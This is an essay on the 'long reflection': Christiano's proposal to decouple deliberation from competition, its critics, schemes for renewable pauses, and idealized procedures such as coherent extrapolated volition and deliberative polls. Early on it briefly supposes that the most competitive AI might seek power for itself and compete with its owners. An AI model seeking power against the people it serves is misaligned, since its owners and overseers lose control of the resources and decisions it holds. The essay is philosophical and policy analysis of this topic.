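In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. By competition he meant activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worried that competition turns people into whatever wins, as they delegate to the first available AI and adopt the ideas that spread best, whether or not they would believe those ideas after careful thought.

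Christiano's example has two rivals, Alice and Bob, who disagree about what the future should look like. They could stop competing until they have worked out what they want. He did not dismiss this, but it would mean halting both the fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. He thought a stop-gap was necessary because such a pause is uncertain and a long way off. Under decoupling, Alice and Bob keep competing but try to prevent the competition from affecting their conclusions. A pause is the special case of decoupling in which they finish deliberating before they start to compete.

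Without AI, they can do this only in part. They might compete now and plan to think later, but thirty years of fighting would leave them different people. Christiano thought AI systems that reliably try to do what their users want could make the separation much cleaner:

1. Alice and Bob each have AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe.
2. The systems become so much better at this than people that Alice loses nothing by withdrawing from the contest, and neither does Bob.
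3. Both of them think, talk and change at whatever pace suits them.
4. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the resources it has gathered, and Bob does the same.

This differs from a handoff because the AI systems gather the means while people decide on the ends. It works only if the systems are competent enough to shield their owners and actually work for them. If the AI that competes best is one that seeks power for itself, Alice has to choose between losing to Bob and building something that will eventually compete with her. The future would then reflect whatever goals the most capable AI systems tend to have. Christiano thought it clear that what people should do about their disagreements shouldn't depend on which values are easiest to give an AI.

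An inspector could test for decoupling by checking whether someone who spends ten years thinking ends up with about the same share of wealth, votes and safety as a neighbour who spends those years competing. Few people today have this protection, apart from some monks and heirs.

Some people would lose from the arrangement. Christiano noted that anyone who simply wants something from Earth to spread through the universe does better if competition decides the outcome. People with a lot of money for advertising would also lose an advantage, and they might use that advantage while they still had it.

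### Persuasion and bargaining

Alice's AI can earn and fight for her, but if it also talked to Bob for her, she would learn much less from him. She needs to hear his best arguments from someone who believes them, and they can settle their differences only by talking. But either of them can also use a conversation to win, by leaving out inconvenient facts or playing on the other's fears. That is why Christiano thought persuasion fits neither category.

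It also brings back the race. If a cleverer Bob might manipulate Alice, she has a reason to become cleverer first, even if she would rather go slowly, and perhaps to rely on an AI she does not yet trust. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants does not prevent this, because the user may want to manipulate someone. The experiments in which AI systems out-argued champion debaters suggest that the advantage of having the better system could be large.

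Christiano suggested some remedies, without much confidence. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and when they met again, neither would know whether the other had become hostile. They might reveal parts of their histories, or each join a new community whose origins both trust. Or they could agree early not to race ahead or manipulate each other, and a whole society could adopt similar norms. He expected the result to be messy.

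Bargaining raises a separate problem of timing. While nobody knows who will end up more powerful, Alice and Bob both gain from promising to treat each other with respect. If they discuss the terms at human speed while their AI systems compete at full speed, then before they have agreed on anything, it could become obvious that Alice will be vastly stronger, and she would no longer need the promise. Christiano suggests that they quickly make a minimal agreement to avoid learning the result of the contest until they have negotiated a better one. A guarantee of continued reflection is the same kind of promise, so its supporters have a reason to seek agreement before it is clear which country or company will lead.

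### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano was uneasy about his own proposal because, if decoupling worked perfectly, nobody's resources would depend on how well they thought. Alice might never bother to consider what her share is for. Bob's community might have such poor habits of argument that it reached insane conclusions. Charlie might be so careless that he eventually built a dangerous AI. Competition would normally reduce their influence, but in a sheltered world they would keep it.

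Wei Dai asked in reply whether human deliberation had got as far as it has only because of competition. He wrote that current standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because countries adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, societies might drift, and nobody knows how to prevent it. People hold beliefs partly to show what sort of person they are, so standards of argument could change as fashions do. New technology can also disrupt these standards unintentionally, as Dai thought cable news and social media had done. He added that much human thinking is a way of competing for status, and wondered what would happen to it once AI systems did the competing. Aldred lists the exchange among readings on how reflection might go wrong from within.

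Christiano saw this as a difference of degree, ranging from a rosy view in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out to a pessimistic view in which nearly everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. He saw little evidence of permanent backsliding, and thought that threats of violence and insecure property had played an essential part in many cases of decline. A sheltered world would remove both. But he suggested to Dai, as a possible example, that Communist China might have changed course only because it was failing to meet basic material needs.

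Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future. He pointed instead to decline around him, including personal attacks in local policy debates and people he had thought sensible who were certain that an American election had been stolen. These are his own impressions of a highly competitive society, so they don't show that shelter from competition causes decline.

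The two also guessed how much of the future's potential value people would lose through bad deliberation. Dai put it at easily more than 50 per cent. He expected that many people would never recover from bad ideas, or would have their AI systems lock those ideas in, and he asked what mechanism would change their minds. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from "hard" ones. He thought the easy failures would come mainly from the power to lock in a poor view, so he favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones.

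On Christiano's numbers, competitive discipline could save about 5 per cent of the future's value, so decoupling is worthwhile if the distortions it prevents would destroy more value than that. On Dai's numbers, even if shelter made thinking only slightly worse, the harm could outweigh the benefits. Neither man derived his figures, and checking them would require a substantive standard for which futures are valuable. Even the more optimistic guess is high, however. Christiano rated the problem as comparable in importance to making AI systems do what people want, although it received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

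### Whether inquiry needs shelter or consequences

This dispute reflects two views of reasoning. One is that inquiry needs shelter, because people who are frightened, hurried or fighting for market share adopt whatever beliefs help them win. The other is that people have no reason to notice their mistakes unless they suffer the consequences. *Democracy as a competitive discovery process* describes a related split over the economy, in which classical liberals praise market competition and critics of markets trust public deliberation.

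*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) argues that competition tests ideas by their consequences. A tribe with sufficiently foolish ideas stops hunting well, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. Without such tests, Larks argues, ideas will spread because they are fun to believe or because people are shamed for rejecting them. Larks's example is that dogma has become more entrenched in universities than in business, since academics depend on the opinion of their peers and firms depend on profit. Larks also expects people in a society without economic growth to compete over fixed resources and invent moral arguments for why they deserve more.

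The comparison with universities is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians are as sheltered from the market as other academics, yet they catch one another's errors because others can check a proof. Whether mistakes become visible may matter more than whether anyone goes bankrupt. Larks also mentions Japan's seclusion under the shoguns and knows of no great advance from that time. But the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out a form of determinants there at about the same time as Leibniz, without contact with him.

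This view has more trouble explaining what competition teaches about values. A country that loses a war learns that its army was weak, but it doesn't learn whether its laws were just, and slaveholding states won many wars. Larks accepts that competition rewards mastery of the physical world and that moral truths may be different. The essay's best reply is that practical work trains habits, such as following a chain of logic and staying open to new arguments, which people can then apply to moral questions. That is plausible, but the same work could train people to reason only about what gives them an advantage.

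In a reply to Larks, Lukas Gloor was less sure which way the effect would go. Without competition, people might reflect more carefully, or adopt extreme values they could never have lived by under ordinary pressures. He also noted that many people form their moral commitments out of desperation about the state of the world. If others have already dealt with poverty and disease, moral reflection may feel like writing a novel one has always meant to write.

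*Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* makes a version of the argument in political theory. It holds that deliberative institutions undermine the competition between political programmes on which democracy depends, and that people with intense preferences and plenty of money can easily hijack these institutions. This counts against using assemblies chosen by lot to meet the practice condition. Under the competitive model the essay favours, politicians have to argue in public to win votes.

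A drafter could try to remove the destructive consequences of competition and keep those that governments can learn from safely, such as losing an election or watching citizens move elsewhere. Christiano suggested that even a mostly decoupled world might allow "safe" competition of this kind, with states competing to be good places to live. Larks doubts that migration is a reliable signal. A society that has no children might attract people from a slightly less happy one that does, and would look like the better society although it could not survive alone. MacAskill's proposal to stop any one country from becoming too populous would weaken the signal further, since the most attractive countries might have to close their borders.

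### How long is enough

While other supporters of a long reflection speak of centuries or even millions of years, Christiano had in mind ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation. When a commenter pressed him about competition to settle space, he said that even that much time might not be realistic, and that he didn't know whether a pause would last long enough for biological humans' deliberation to matter.

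His doubt was not about the value lost by waiting, which he put at roughly a billionth of the future's value per year. At that rate, a delay of ten thousand years would lose a thousandth of one per cent, and a pause that saved one per cent would be worth ten million years of delay. The estimate leaves out people who are alive now. Someone with a fatal illness would lose far more than a billionth of their own future's value from a ten-year delay to medicine.

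Slow reflection is hard to protect because rivals won't wait for it. Christiano's best guess, which he didn't think especially likely, was that parties would first quickly reach agreements to protect slow thinkers from a huge competitive loss. People would then take years or decades to decide what to do with their shares. Slow human reflection would therefore depend on a fast negotiation, presumably conducted largely by AI systems.

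A fixed number of years is a poor way to write the condition. If a decade brings a century's worth of technological change, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, ten years of reflection would have to cover a hundred years of decisions. A drafter would do better to tie the time to each decision, for example by requiring several years of public debate before any irreversible step.

Dai now thinks time is the wrong thing to ask for, or at least not enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objects that the phrase "long reflection" makes it sound as if people only need longer to think. He lists flaws that more thinking might not repair: people have no workable moral theory, overrate their own competence at philosophy and strategy, treat morality as a status game, and are easy to manipulate. He hopes for a long process of correction, because humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress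 on these problems before. He wants to preserve the environment in which that happened and give nobody the power to derail the process for good.

This is hard to combine with a sheltered world. If his 2021 suspicion was right, the environment that produced the progress included war and conquest, so preserving it would mean preserving some of what Christiano wanted to shield people from.

Toby Ord, whose book popularized the long reflection, replied in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He would ideally allow thousands of years, and he has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions before losing an appreciable fraction of the future. He argued that people made dramatic moral progress over the past three thousand years, although few of them had the freedom to think about such questions. In his view, if humanity removes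 the traps it could get stuck in and then waits long enough, it should succeed. Dai objected that human flaws are among the traps. Overconfident people might end the process early, so he doesn't expect humanity to be secure until the correction is mostly finished. Ord answered that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

### One month at a time

Almost no government would agree today to pause for a thousand years. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with one month. The country that leads in AI might be able to pause frontier development for that long on its own without losing its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need another, and later a few more. They would make each decision with better information and AI advice than anyone has now, and the pause would last as long as it turned out to be needed.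 A little reflection might also show them how much more reflection they should do.

The essay, which Forethought published with a warning that it is unpolished, gives a second example. Once AI systems reach human level and reliably do what people want, the leading country invites every other country to a constitutional convention. The delegates have a month to decide how to allocate resources in space and what rights AI systems should have. If they can't finish, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

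The plan depends heavily on how fast the steps grow. If a pause can be renewed only a month at a time, lasting a century takes 1,199 renewals, and even if each has a 99 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is about six in a million. If each renewal is twice as long as the period before it, a century takes ten renewals, and the chance that all of them pass is about 35 per cent even if each has only a 90 per cent chance. So a drafter who favours the plan should make each renewal longer than the last.

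Dictators can extend their power by the same arithmetic, a danger MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might be able to secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Six such extensions would give them more than twelve centuries in total. Values can become fixed in the same way, starting from a minimal set of shared norms. Nobody has to plan the whole process, and the point of no return may come long before anyone has the means to hold power forever.

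Outsiders could find it difficult to tell whether a government that extends a pause in AI development every year, on the advice of its own AI systems, is reflecting responsibly or protecting its position. A guarantee could give the power to renew the pause to people who gain nothing from it, and end the government's term on a fixed date whether or not the pause ends. It could also require wider agreement for each longer renewal. That would slow a would-be dictator, but it would also make it easier for a few impatient countries to end a sensible pause.

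### Who would enforce a long pause

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that a reflection lasting centuries would need an oppressive authority. In ordinary life, millions of small choices move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to social changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to a world government. He expects that people would grow used to a static world and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

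Hanson's fear of stagnation resembles the one in Larks's essay and has the same weakness, because both describe a stricter pause than Ord and MacAskill want. Larks says a ban on growth is only one reading of MacAskill, chosen to find out what could go wrong. Ord calls Hanson's version a straw man. He and MacAskill want to delay radical steps, such as building a superintelligent AI or spreading humanity through the galaxy, but let other technology continue to develop. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times.

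They therefore disagree less than the title of Hanson's post suggests, but two disagreements remain. One is about values. Hanson's "Age of Em" is a possible future in which computer copies of human minds do nearly all the work. Many people find it horrifying. In a forum discussion of his post, Hanson said that this future probably contains more of what he values than the present world does, and that he would prefer it to a reflection that never ends. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, wants a pause because survival is not enough, since humanity might survive as something like "a galactic slave-owning oligarchy".

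The other concerns enforcement, which could be extensive even for a short list of forbidden steps. To stop anyone from building a superintelligent AI, an authority would have to watch the world's large computing facilities, and it might have to watch much smaller ones as methods improved. Critics object that some irreversible decisions would have to come before any long reflection, and setting up this authority would be one of them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes some comfort that governments of the present kind would manage a whole world badly and probably wouldn't last. He worries more about a competent world government with bad values, which might decide to stay on Earth for good. An authority able to protect a thousand years of reflection would have to be competent, so the drafter cannot rely on it to fail.

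## Idealized procedures

An idealized procedure describes how people would deliberate under improved conditions and treats the result as authoritative. Under this approach, the guarantee would count as kept if society followed the conclusions people would reach by thinking without error, pressure or hurry, even if nobody had the time to do so. This could suit a drafter who trusts no government to protect a debate lasting centuries, because a description of a debate doesn't need protection. The drafter can also make the conditions as demanding as they like, because nobody has to meet them.

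But somebody has to choose the conditions, and philosophers and AI researchers have chosen very different ones.

### Fully informed advisers

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no special interests or passions concerning particular people, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth arrived at this list by asking what makes people distrust a judge, such as not knowing the facts, being unable to picture the victim's position, or being related to the accused. He left out moral knowledge because including it would make the definition circular.

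Richard Brandt replaced the observer with a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he asked which desires would survive if a person brought the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. A man who despises manual work because his father did might lose the feeling after thinking often enough about where it came from. Brandt limited the facts to those that current science and public evidence support, which keeps the test feasible for a real person. He also excluded flattery, rewards and moral exhortation, because these could instil a desire regardless of the facts. He accepted that an odd desire fixed firmly enough in childhood might survive exposure to all the relevant facts and would then count as rational.

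In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what a fully informed counterpart of that person would want the actual person to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A counterpart who knew this would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton makes the counterpart an adviser because the counterpart's desires for himself would be useless as a guide. Someone who knows everything, for example, has no wish to buy a map. The counterpart has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. He need not be impartial, because the account concerns only one person's good. When Railton turns to morality, he adds that everyone's interests count equally.

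Under a guarantee built on Railton's version, a court would ask whether each citizen's counterpart would want the actual citizen to live under a given law. This could correct some terrible mistakes, because a slaveholder's counterpart knows exactly what it is like to be a slave. But he might know this and not care, since nothing in the conditions ensures that knowledge leads to sympathy.

### Habermas's rules for discussion

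Jürgen Habermas, who also wrote the argument about chosen genes, thought a lone adviser was the wrong model. A moral rule binds many people, and any of them may have an objection that nobody else would think of. He therefore idealized a conversation, using rules that the legal theorist Robert Alexy had formulated:

- Everyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any claim.
- Anyone may introduce any claim.
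- Anyone may express attitudes, wishes and needs.
- No coercion, inside the discussion or outside it, may keep people from using these rights.

A moral rule is valid, on this view, if everyone affected could accept what its general observance would foreseeably do to everyone's interests.

Habermas chose these conditions because he thought that anyone who argues seriously already relies on them. Someone who says "we convinced ourselves of this by silencing the people who disagreed" has misused the word "convinced". A weakness of this defence is that it shows only what people must accept while they are arguing, and a dictator can decline to argue. The rules also don't require participants to be informed. Habermas expected the discussion to bring out the facts, but a group could follow every rule and remain misinformed.

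Habermas initially called these conditions the "ideal speech situation", but later regretted the phrase because readers took it for a blueprint of a society. He insisted that real people must hold the discussion and that no philosopher can work out its result alone, so his rules are a standard for judging actual debates. Society D, which lives by inherited religious authority, would fall well short of that standard if its members may not question scripture itself. Society C, where everyone consults an AI first, could formally meet it, since nobody stops its citizens from questioning anything.

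### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal to give an AI system far more powerful than humanity. He feared that any list of moral principles would carry its programmers' mistakes into the permanent future, and wanted the system to work out what humanity would want instead. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for that sense. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to everyone alive, under these conditions:

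- People knew more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew what was in it.
- They thought faster, or better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simple method after another week of thought.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred plans to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but he really hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. His volition leaves out the murder.
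- They had grown up further together. The system models people influencing one another, because nobody's values develop in a padded cell.
- Their wishes converge and cohere. The system acts only where extrapolated people largely agree. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent can outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent.
- They would want the extrapolation done this way. A person's volition counts only the desires that he would want it to count.

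Yudkowsky deliberately left wisdom and kindness off the list. Letting the programmers define wisdom would amount to "taking over the world by proxy". A system also can't find out what is wise by asking what people would call wise if they were wiser, because asking that already requires a definition of wisdom. It can ask what they would call wise if they knew more and thought faster, then ask those improved people the same question, and repeat. Each round starts from what people actually think.

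The system also tracks how uncertain the extrapolation is ("spread"), how far the extrapolation contradicts itself ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain to the actual person ("distance"). In the first draft, as these increased, instructions to do something lost force much faster than warnings against doing something. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can grasp, that is a good reason not to destroy any cheesecake but a poor reason to make everyone eat it. Yudkowsky soon decided that such rules might belong to a later stage, because they could make it too hard for people to improve the system itself.

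The procedure can produce outcomes that its own author would consider bad. If 80 per cent of extrapolated people turned out to be selfish, they could vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. Instead, he considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. But he recognized that a judge from 1800 who looked at the America of 2000 might have vetoed it out of horror at interracial marriage.

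Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restates the idea and recommends it only to builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

### A person in a protected simulation

Paul Christiano, who later proposed decoupling deliberation from competition, tried to make such a goal exact enough for mathematics. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, but believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions. The definition works roughly as follows:

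1. Describe one person's brain precisely enough that a mathematical function gives its response to any input.
2. Define a simple imaginary environment around that brain, which nothing outside can influence.
3. Give the person a computer there with practically unlimited power, and as much time as he wants.
4. Let him think, run experiments, copy himself, or build a whole society of advisers.
5. Take whatever he finally writes down as the measure of how good each outcome is.

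Running this program would be impossible, so the AI system has to reason about what the program would produce, as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation that nobody could finish.

This list includes almost nothing about good reasoning. Christiano wanted to commit to as little philosophy as possible while there was a risk of catastrophe, and to leave the rest to somebody with more time. If empathy or debate with others matters, the person in the simulation can discover that and arrange it. The plan therefore depends on the person and his first few decisions. One commenter pointed out that it would fail with a village fool and asked how anyone could know that an ordinary clever person was clever enough. Someone left alone for centuries might also go mad, or become attached to a bad theory and build his advisers to agree with it.

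The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, contains a later form of the idea. The report is mainly about getting an AI system to say honestly what it knows. It suggests that, given such a system, people could define good outcomes through a chain of deliberators, each living somewhere safe and helping to choose who deliberates next and under what conditions. The first deliberator can be an ordinary person on an ordinary day, who only has to recognize somebody slightly better placed to judge. This avoids a direct jump to one isolated genius. But it is a form of stepwise approval, so small errors of judgement can add up along the chain, just as small shifts in values do.

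### Whether one person could know everything

Connie Rosati and David Sobel argued in the 1990s that a fully informed version of a person may be impossible, or may not be the same person. They were criticizing the adviser theories, but the objection also applies to extrapolated volition.

Sobel held that people can learn many facts about what a way of life is like only by living it. To advise a woman from Society D, her counterpart would have to know what it is like both to live there in complete faith and to be a sceptic in a large city. If the counterpart lives as a sceptic first, she can no longer experience a faith that has never met doubt, and if she lives as a believer first, she will experience the city as a former believer.

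Sobel considered a repair in which the counterpart lives each life, forgets it, lives the next, and finally remembers them all at once. But he saw no reason to trust the judgement of somebody who had just regained the memories of hundreds of incompatible lives. She might be too shocked to judge, and she might have no common standard for comparing the memories. She might also see the actual woman the way people now see someone with severe brain damage, and think her better off dead.

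Rosati emphasized personality. Being shy, devout, or quick to anger makes people notice some things and miss others. A person's idealized counterpart, able to appreciate every possible life, would need to be free of such limits, and the actual person could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should settle what is good for her.

The most promising reply replaces the single adviser with several counterparts, who could each live one life and report to the others. The woman could then take seriously whatever most of them recommended. This avoids the problem of incompatible memories, but someone has to specify how the counterparts vote. A more modest reply is that advice can be good without being perfect. Lonnie's counterpart needs to know about dehydration but not about life as a monk. Rosati and Sobel's argument is a much more serious objection when a drafter wants the procedure to settle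 questions about whole ways of life, which are largely what a guarantee of reflection is for.

### Why improve the judge at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies adding improvements such as full information. We ask someone with a reliable watch for the time because her belief tracks a fact that doesn't depend on her. A philosopher who thinks that moral facts exist independently can defend full information in the same way. But many supporters of idealized procedures hold that the improved person's response is what makes something valuable, so there is no independent fact about value for her response to track. Enoch suspected that they add the improvements only to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that milk was good for Lonnie because he wanted it.

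Sobel had attacked full information but later defended some idealization against Enoch. He argued that someone who wants milk without knowing what it will do to him doesn't really desire what he will get, so information makes a desire fit its real object. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealization can differ. He holds that the core of the theory that a person's good depends on her attitudes calls for some idealization, though not the kind most of its supporters have in mind.

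Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, accepts something like Sobel's defence but thinks it covers too little. In his example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Telling Alfred the truth corrects a mistake about means, but most uses of idealization do more. For example, a woman who longs for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't has two conflicting desires, and no fact about the world shows which one she should keep.

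Carlsmith looks at three ways of choosing the conditions. The first relies on nothing about the person. Full information is the best candidate here, since it leaves a person nothing more to learn from the world. But a being that knew everything would need a brain perhaps the size of a galaxy, and might recommend filling the world with patterns of light whose appeal it could not explain. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone would let a dog's all-knowing counterpart decide whether to put the dog down. A drafter who adds calmness or empathy to the conditions is making a value judgement, because the facts alone don't show that people judge better when they are calm.

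The second way uses the conditions that the person actually favours. But people have conflicting views about this as well. It also puts their present opinion about procedure beyond criticism, yet someone who finds that her favourite method would destroy a value she cherishes may reasonably blame the method. The third way uses the conditions she would favour if she were idealized, which is circular. Almost any process can lead her to favour that same process, just as thorough conditioning always passes the later-self test.

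Any stopping point seems arbitrary too. Suppose the right answer is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten checking every step. It is hard to say why the procedure should not use a hundred copies, or add another team to check the checkers.

### Two memoirs in two orders

The order in which someone learns the same information can change the conclusion they reach. Nadia is deciding how to divide her estate between her children and strangers in need. She has two truthful memoirs to read, one by the survivor of a famine and one by a woman whose parents gave everything to charity and neglected her. At first, Nadia wants to leave 50 per cent to strangers. The survivor's memoir pulls her towards 100 per cent and the daughter's towards 0. The table shows what happens under two assumptions about how strongly each book moves her.

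| How a memoir moves Nadia | Survivor's memoir first | Daughter's memoir first |
|---|---|---|
| Always halfway to its own extreme | 50, then 75, then 37.5 | 50, then 25, then 62.5 |
| A tenth of the way if it goes against her current leaning, otherwise halfway | 50, then 75, then 67.5 | 50, then 25, then 32.5 |

Nadia has the same information in every case, but where she ends up depends on the order in which she reads the books. If each book moves her halfway toward its side, the last one decides which side she ends on. If she resists what goes against her leaning, the first one does. More time doesn't help. If she rereads the books in turn forever, in the first case she ends up swinging between about 33 and 67. In the second case, rereading makes her more extreme, and she settles between 82 and 91 if she began with the survivor and between 9 and 18 if she began with the daughter.

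A defender can say that an ideal reader would hold both books in mind at once. But that reader must still weight them, and whoever chooses the weights largely decides the answer to Nadia's question. Equal weights leave the reader at 50, while weighting each memoir by the number of people in a similar position would move the reader sharply towards the strangers.

The versions do agree on some things, and Carlsmith offers this as one reply to his own worries. His possible idealized selves may want very different things, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Another reply is to hope that widely different procedures converge if they run long enough. Lukas Gloor, commenting on the essay, warned that this is a good bet mainly for people who are unsure of their values, because someone with firm convictions may give up something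 worth fighting for in exchange for a somewhat arbitrary result.

Yudkowsky expected that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He accepted this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He worried more about programmers who try procedures until they like the answer, and would allow them about three attempts, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. In Nadia's case, his system would record a wide spread and leave the choice open. This suggests a limited use for idealized procedures in a guarantee, where a court could strike down a measure that every reasonable version of the procedure rejects without claiming to know which version is right.

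### Prediction or deliberation

Suppose an AI system works out overnight what the citizens of Society C would think about eating meat after a thousand years of careful reflection, and the government makes the answer law. The citizens' actual conclusions do not affect the law, which would be the same if they had spent a year arguing and reached the opposite view. They keep their freedom to deliberate, and perhaps their ability, but lose their influence over the outcome. A supporter can still say that the citizens' own values produced the law. The arrangement differs from a handoff only in that the AI predicts the citizens' judgment instead of judging for them.

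It is also unclear whether anyone has deliberated. A model detailed enough to reproduce a person's thinking may itself be a thinking person. In that case a copy of the person has deliberated, and the drafter has to ask what rights the copy has and whether it agreed to a thousand years of work. If the model is cruder, nobody has deliberated and the government has acted on a forecast. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid creating such people and hoped that approximate predictions about a whole population would be good enough. He admitted that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results.

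One critic of the long reflection argues that actual deliberation is no better than an idealized procedure. To protect people's thinking from bad influences and let good ones through, an authority would already have to understand good reasoning well enough to calculate the answer. If it kept adjusting the conditions, the citizens would only be acting out the calculation. The critic is partly right, since any guarantee needs some view of which influences are bad. But an authority can forbid secret drugging without knowing what undrugged people will decide, just as a referee can enforce the rules of chess without knowing who will win.

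Holding the debate also has advantages over predicting it. If the prediction is wrong, citizens who have not thought about the question will have trouble noticing. If it is right, they will be like Alison Hills's Eleanor, who accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong and has no reasons of her own to apply to leather shoes.

Yudkowsky shared some of this concern. He wanted the system to provide "emergency first aid" and perhaps a small set of background rules, and to leave the rest of the future to people, who would eventually vote directly. He denied that its output had any moral authority. He even wanted its reasoning kept secret, because people who could look up their extrapolated opinions might stop forming their own, leaving the system nothing to extrapolate. Secrecy protects the practice of reflection but gives citizens less influence, since they can hardly contest a decision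 that nobody will explain to them.

Carlsmith would treat idealized selves as advisers. He imagines a civilization made of copies of himself, free to explore and change themselves for as long as they like, which reports what it values. He would trust its early reports, trust later ones less as the copies became stranger, and always decide for himself whether to listen. A guarantee could adopt this approach by letting anyone publish a simulated verdict, labelled as such, and giving it no legal force until actual people had debated it. Waiting for that debate would lose the speed that made prediction attractive, which could be a serious loss in an urgent danger.

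### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent more than three decades putting real people in somewhat better conditions for deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives briefing materials that advisers from opposing sides have checked, and discusses the issues in small groups with trained moderators. The groups put questions to competing experts, and everyone then answers the questionnaire again in private. Fishkin's conditions are good information, balance between arguments, a diverse group, participants who weigh arguments sincerely, and equal consideration of arguments regardless of who makes them. Each is meant to correct a common problem in how people form opinions, such as one-sided news or talking only to friends. The groups don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to conform.

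In September 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of roughly 800 answered the same questions at home. Fishkin and his colleagues report that the most partisan proposals on both sides lost support. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 60 per cent to about 20. Each party's feelings towards the other warmed by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in both their voting intentions and their actual votes, which Fishkin's team attributes to greater political engagement.

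Cass Sunstein's like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme, and differences in design probably explain much of the contrast with Fishkin's groups. Sunstein's groups had to try to reach a decision, while Fishkin's were mixed, had balanced materials and moderators, and answered in private. Modest improvements in conditions can therefore change where people end up, which gives some support both to idealizing and to Carlsmith's worry that the result depends on the procedure. Moving towards the middle also doesn't prove that people are moving towards the truth, since a poll in a slaveholding state with balanced briefings might have settled on milder slavery.

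Later polls have moved online and grown. A 2021 event on climate and energy had about 960 deliberators and a control group of about 670, and an automated moderator managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet members to talk. Opinion shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions. In 2023 Meta sponsored a forum on how AI chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta was not bound to follow the results. A sponsor also helps decide which questions people discuss, and the other conditions do not correct for questions left off the agenda.

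Organizers could measure some of the indeterminacy that troubles philosophers by running the same poll several times with separate samples, different but equally balanced briefings, and different orders of arguments. A legislature would have good reason to take the results seriously if they agreed. If they varied as Nadia's did, the organizers would know not to claim they had found out what the public would think.

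### Whether people would accept the outcome

In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 American online workers about ways to settle moral disagreements. The sample was not nationally representative. The workers disagreed strongly on particular questions. For instance, about 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. More than 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on such questions within ten years.

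Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then asked whether good social policy comes from each of seven procedures: democracy, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, maximizing consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. They asked first about the procedures in general, and then about the same procedures in a future society whose members are far cleverer, better educated and better intentioned than people today. In a third version, the procedure in that society reaches a conclusion opposite to the respondent's view, and in a fourth, that conclusion is about abortion.

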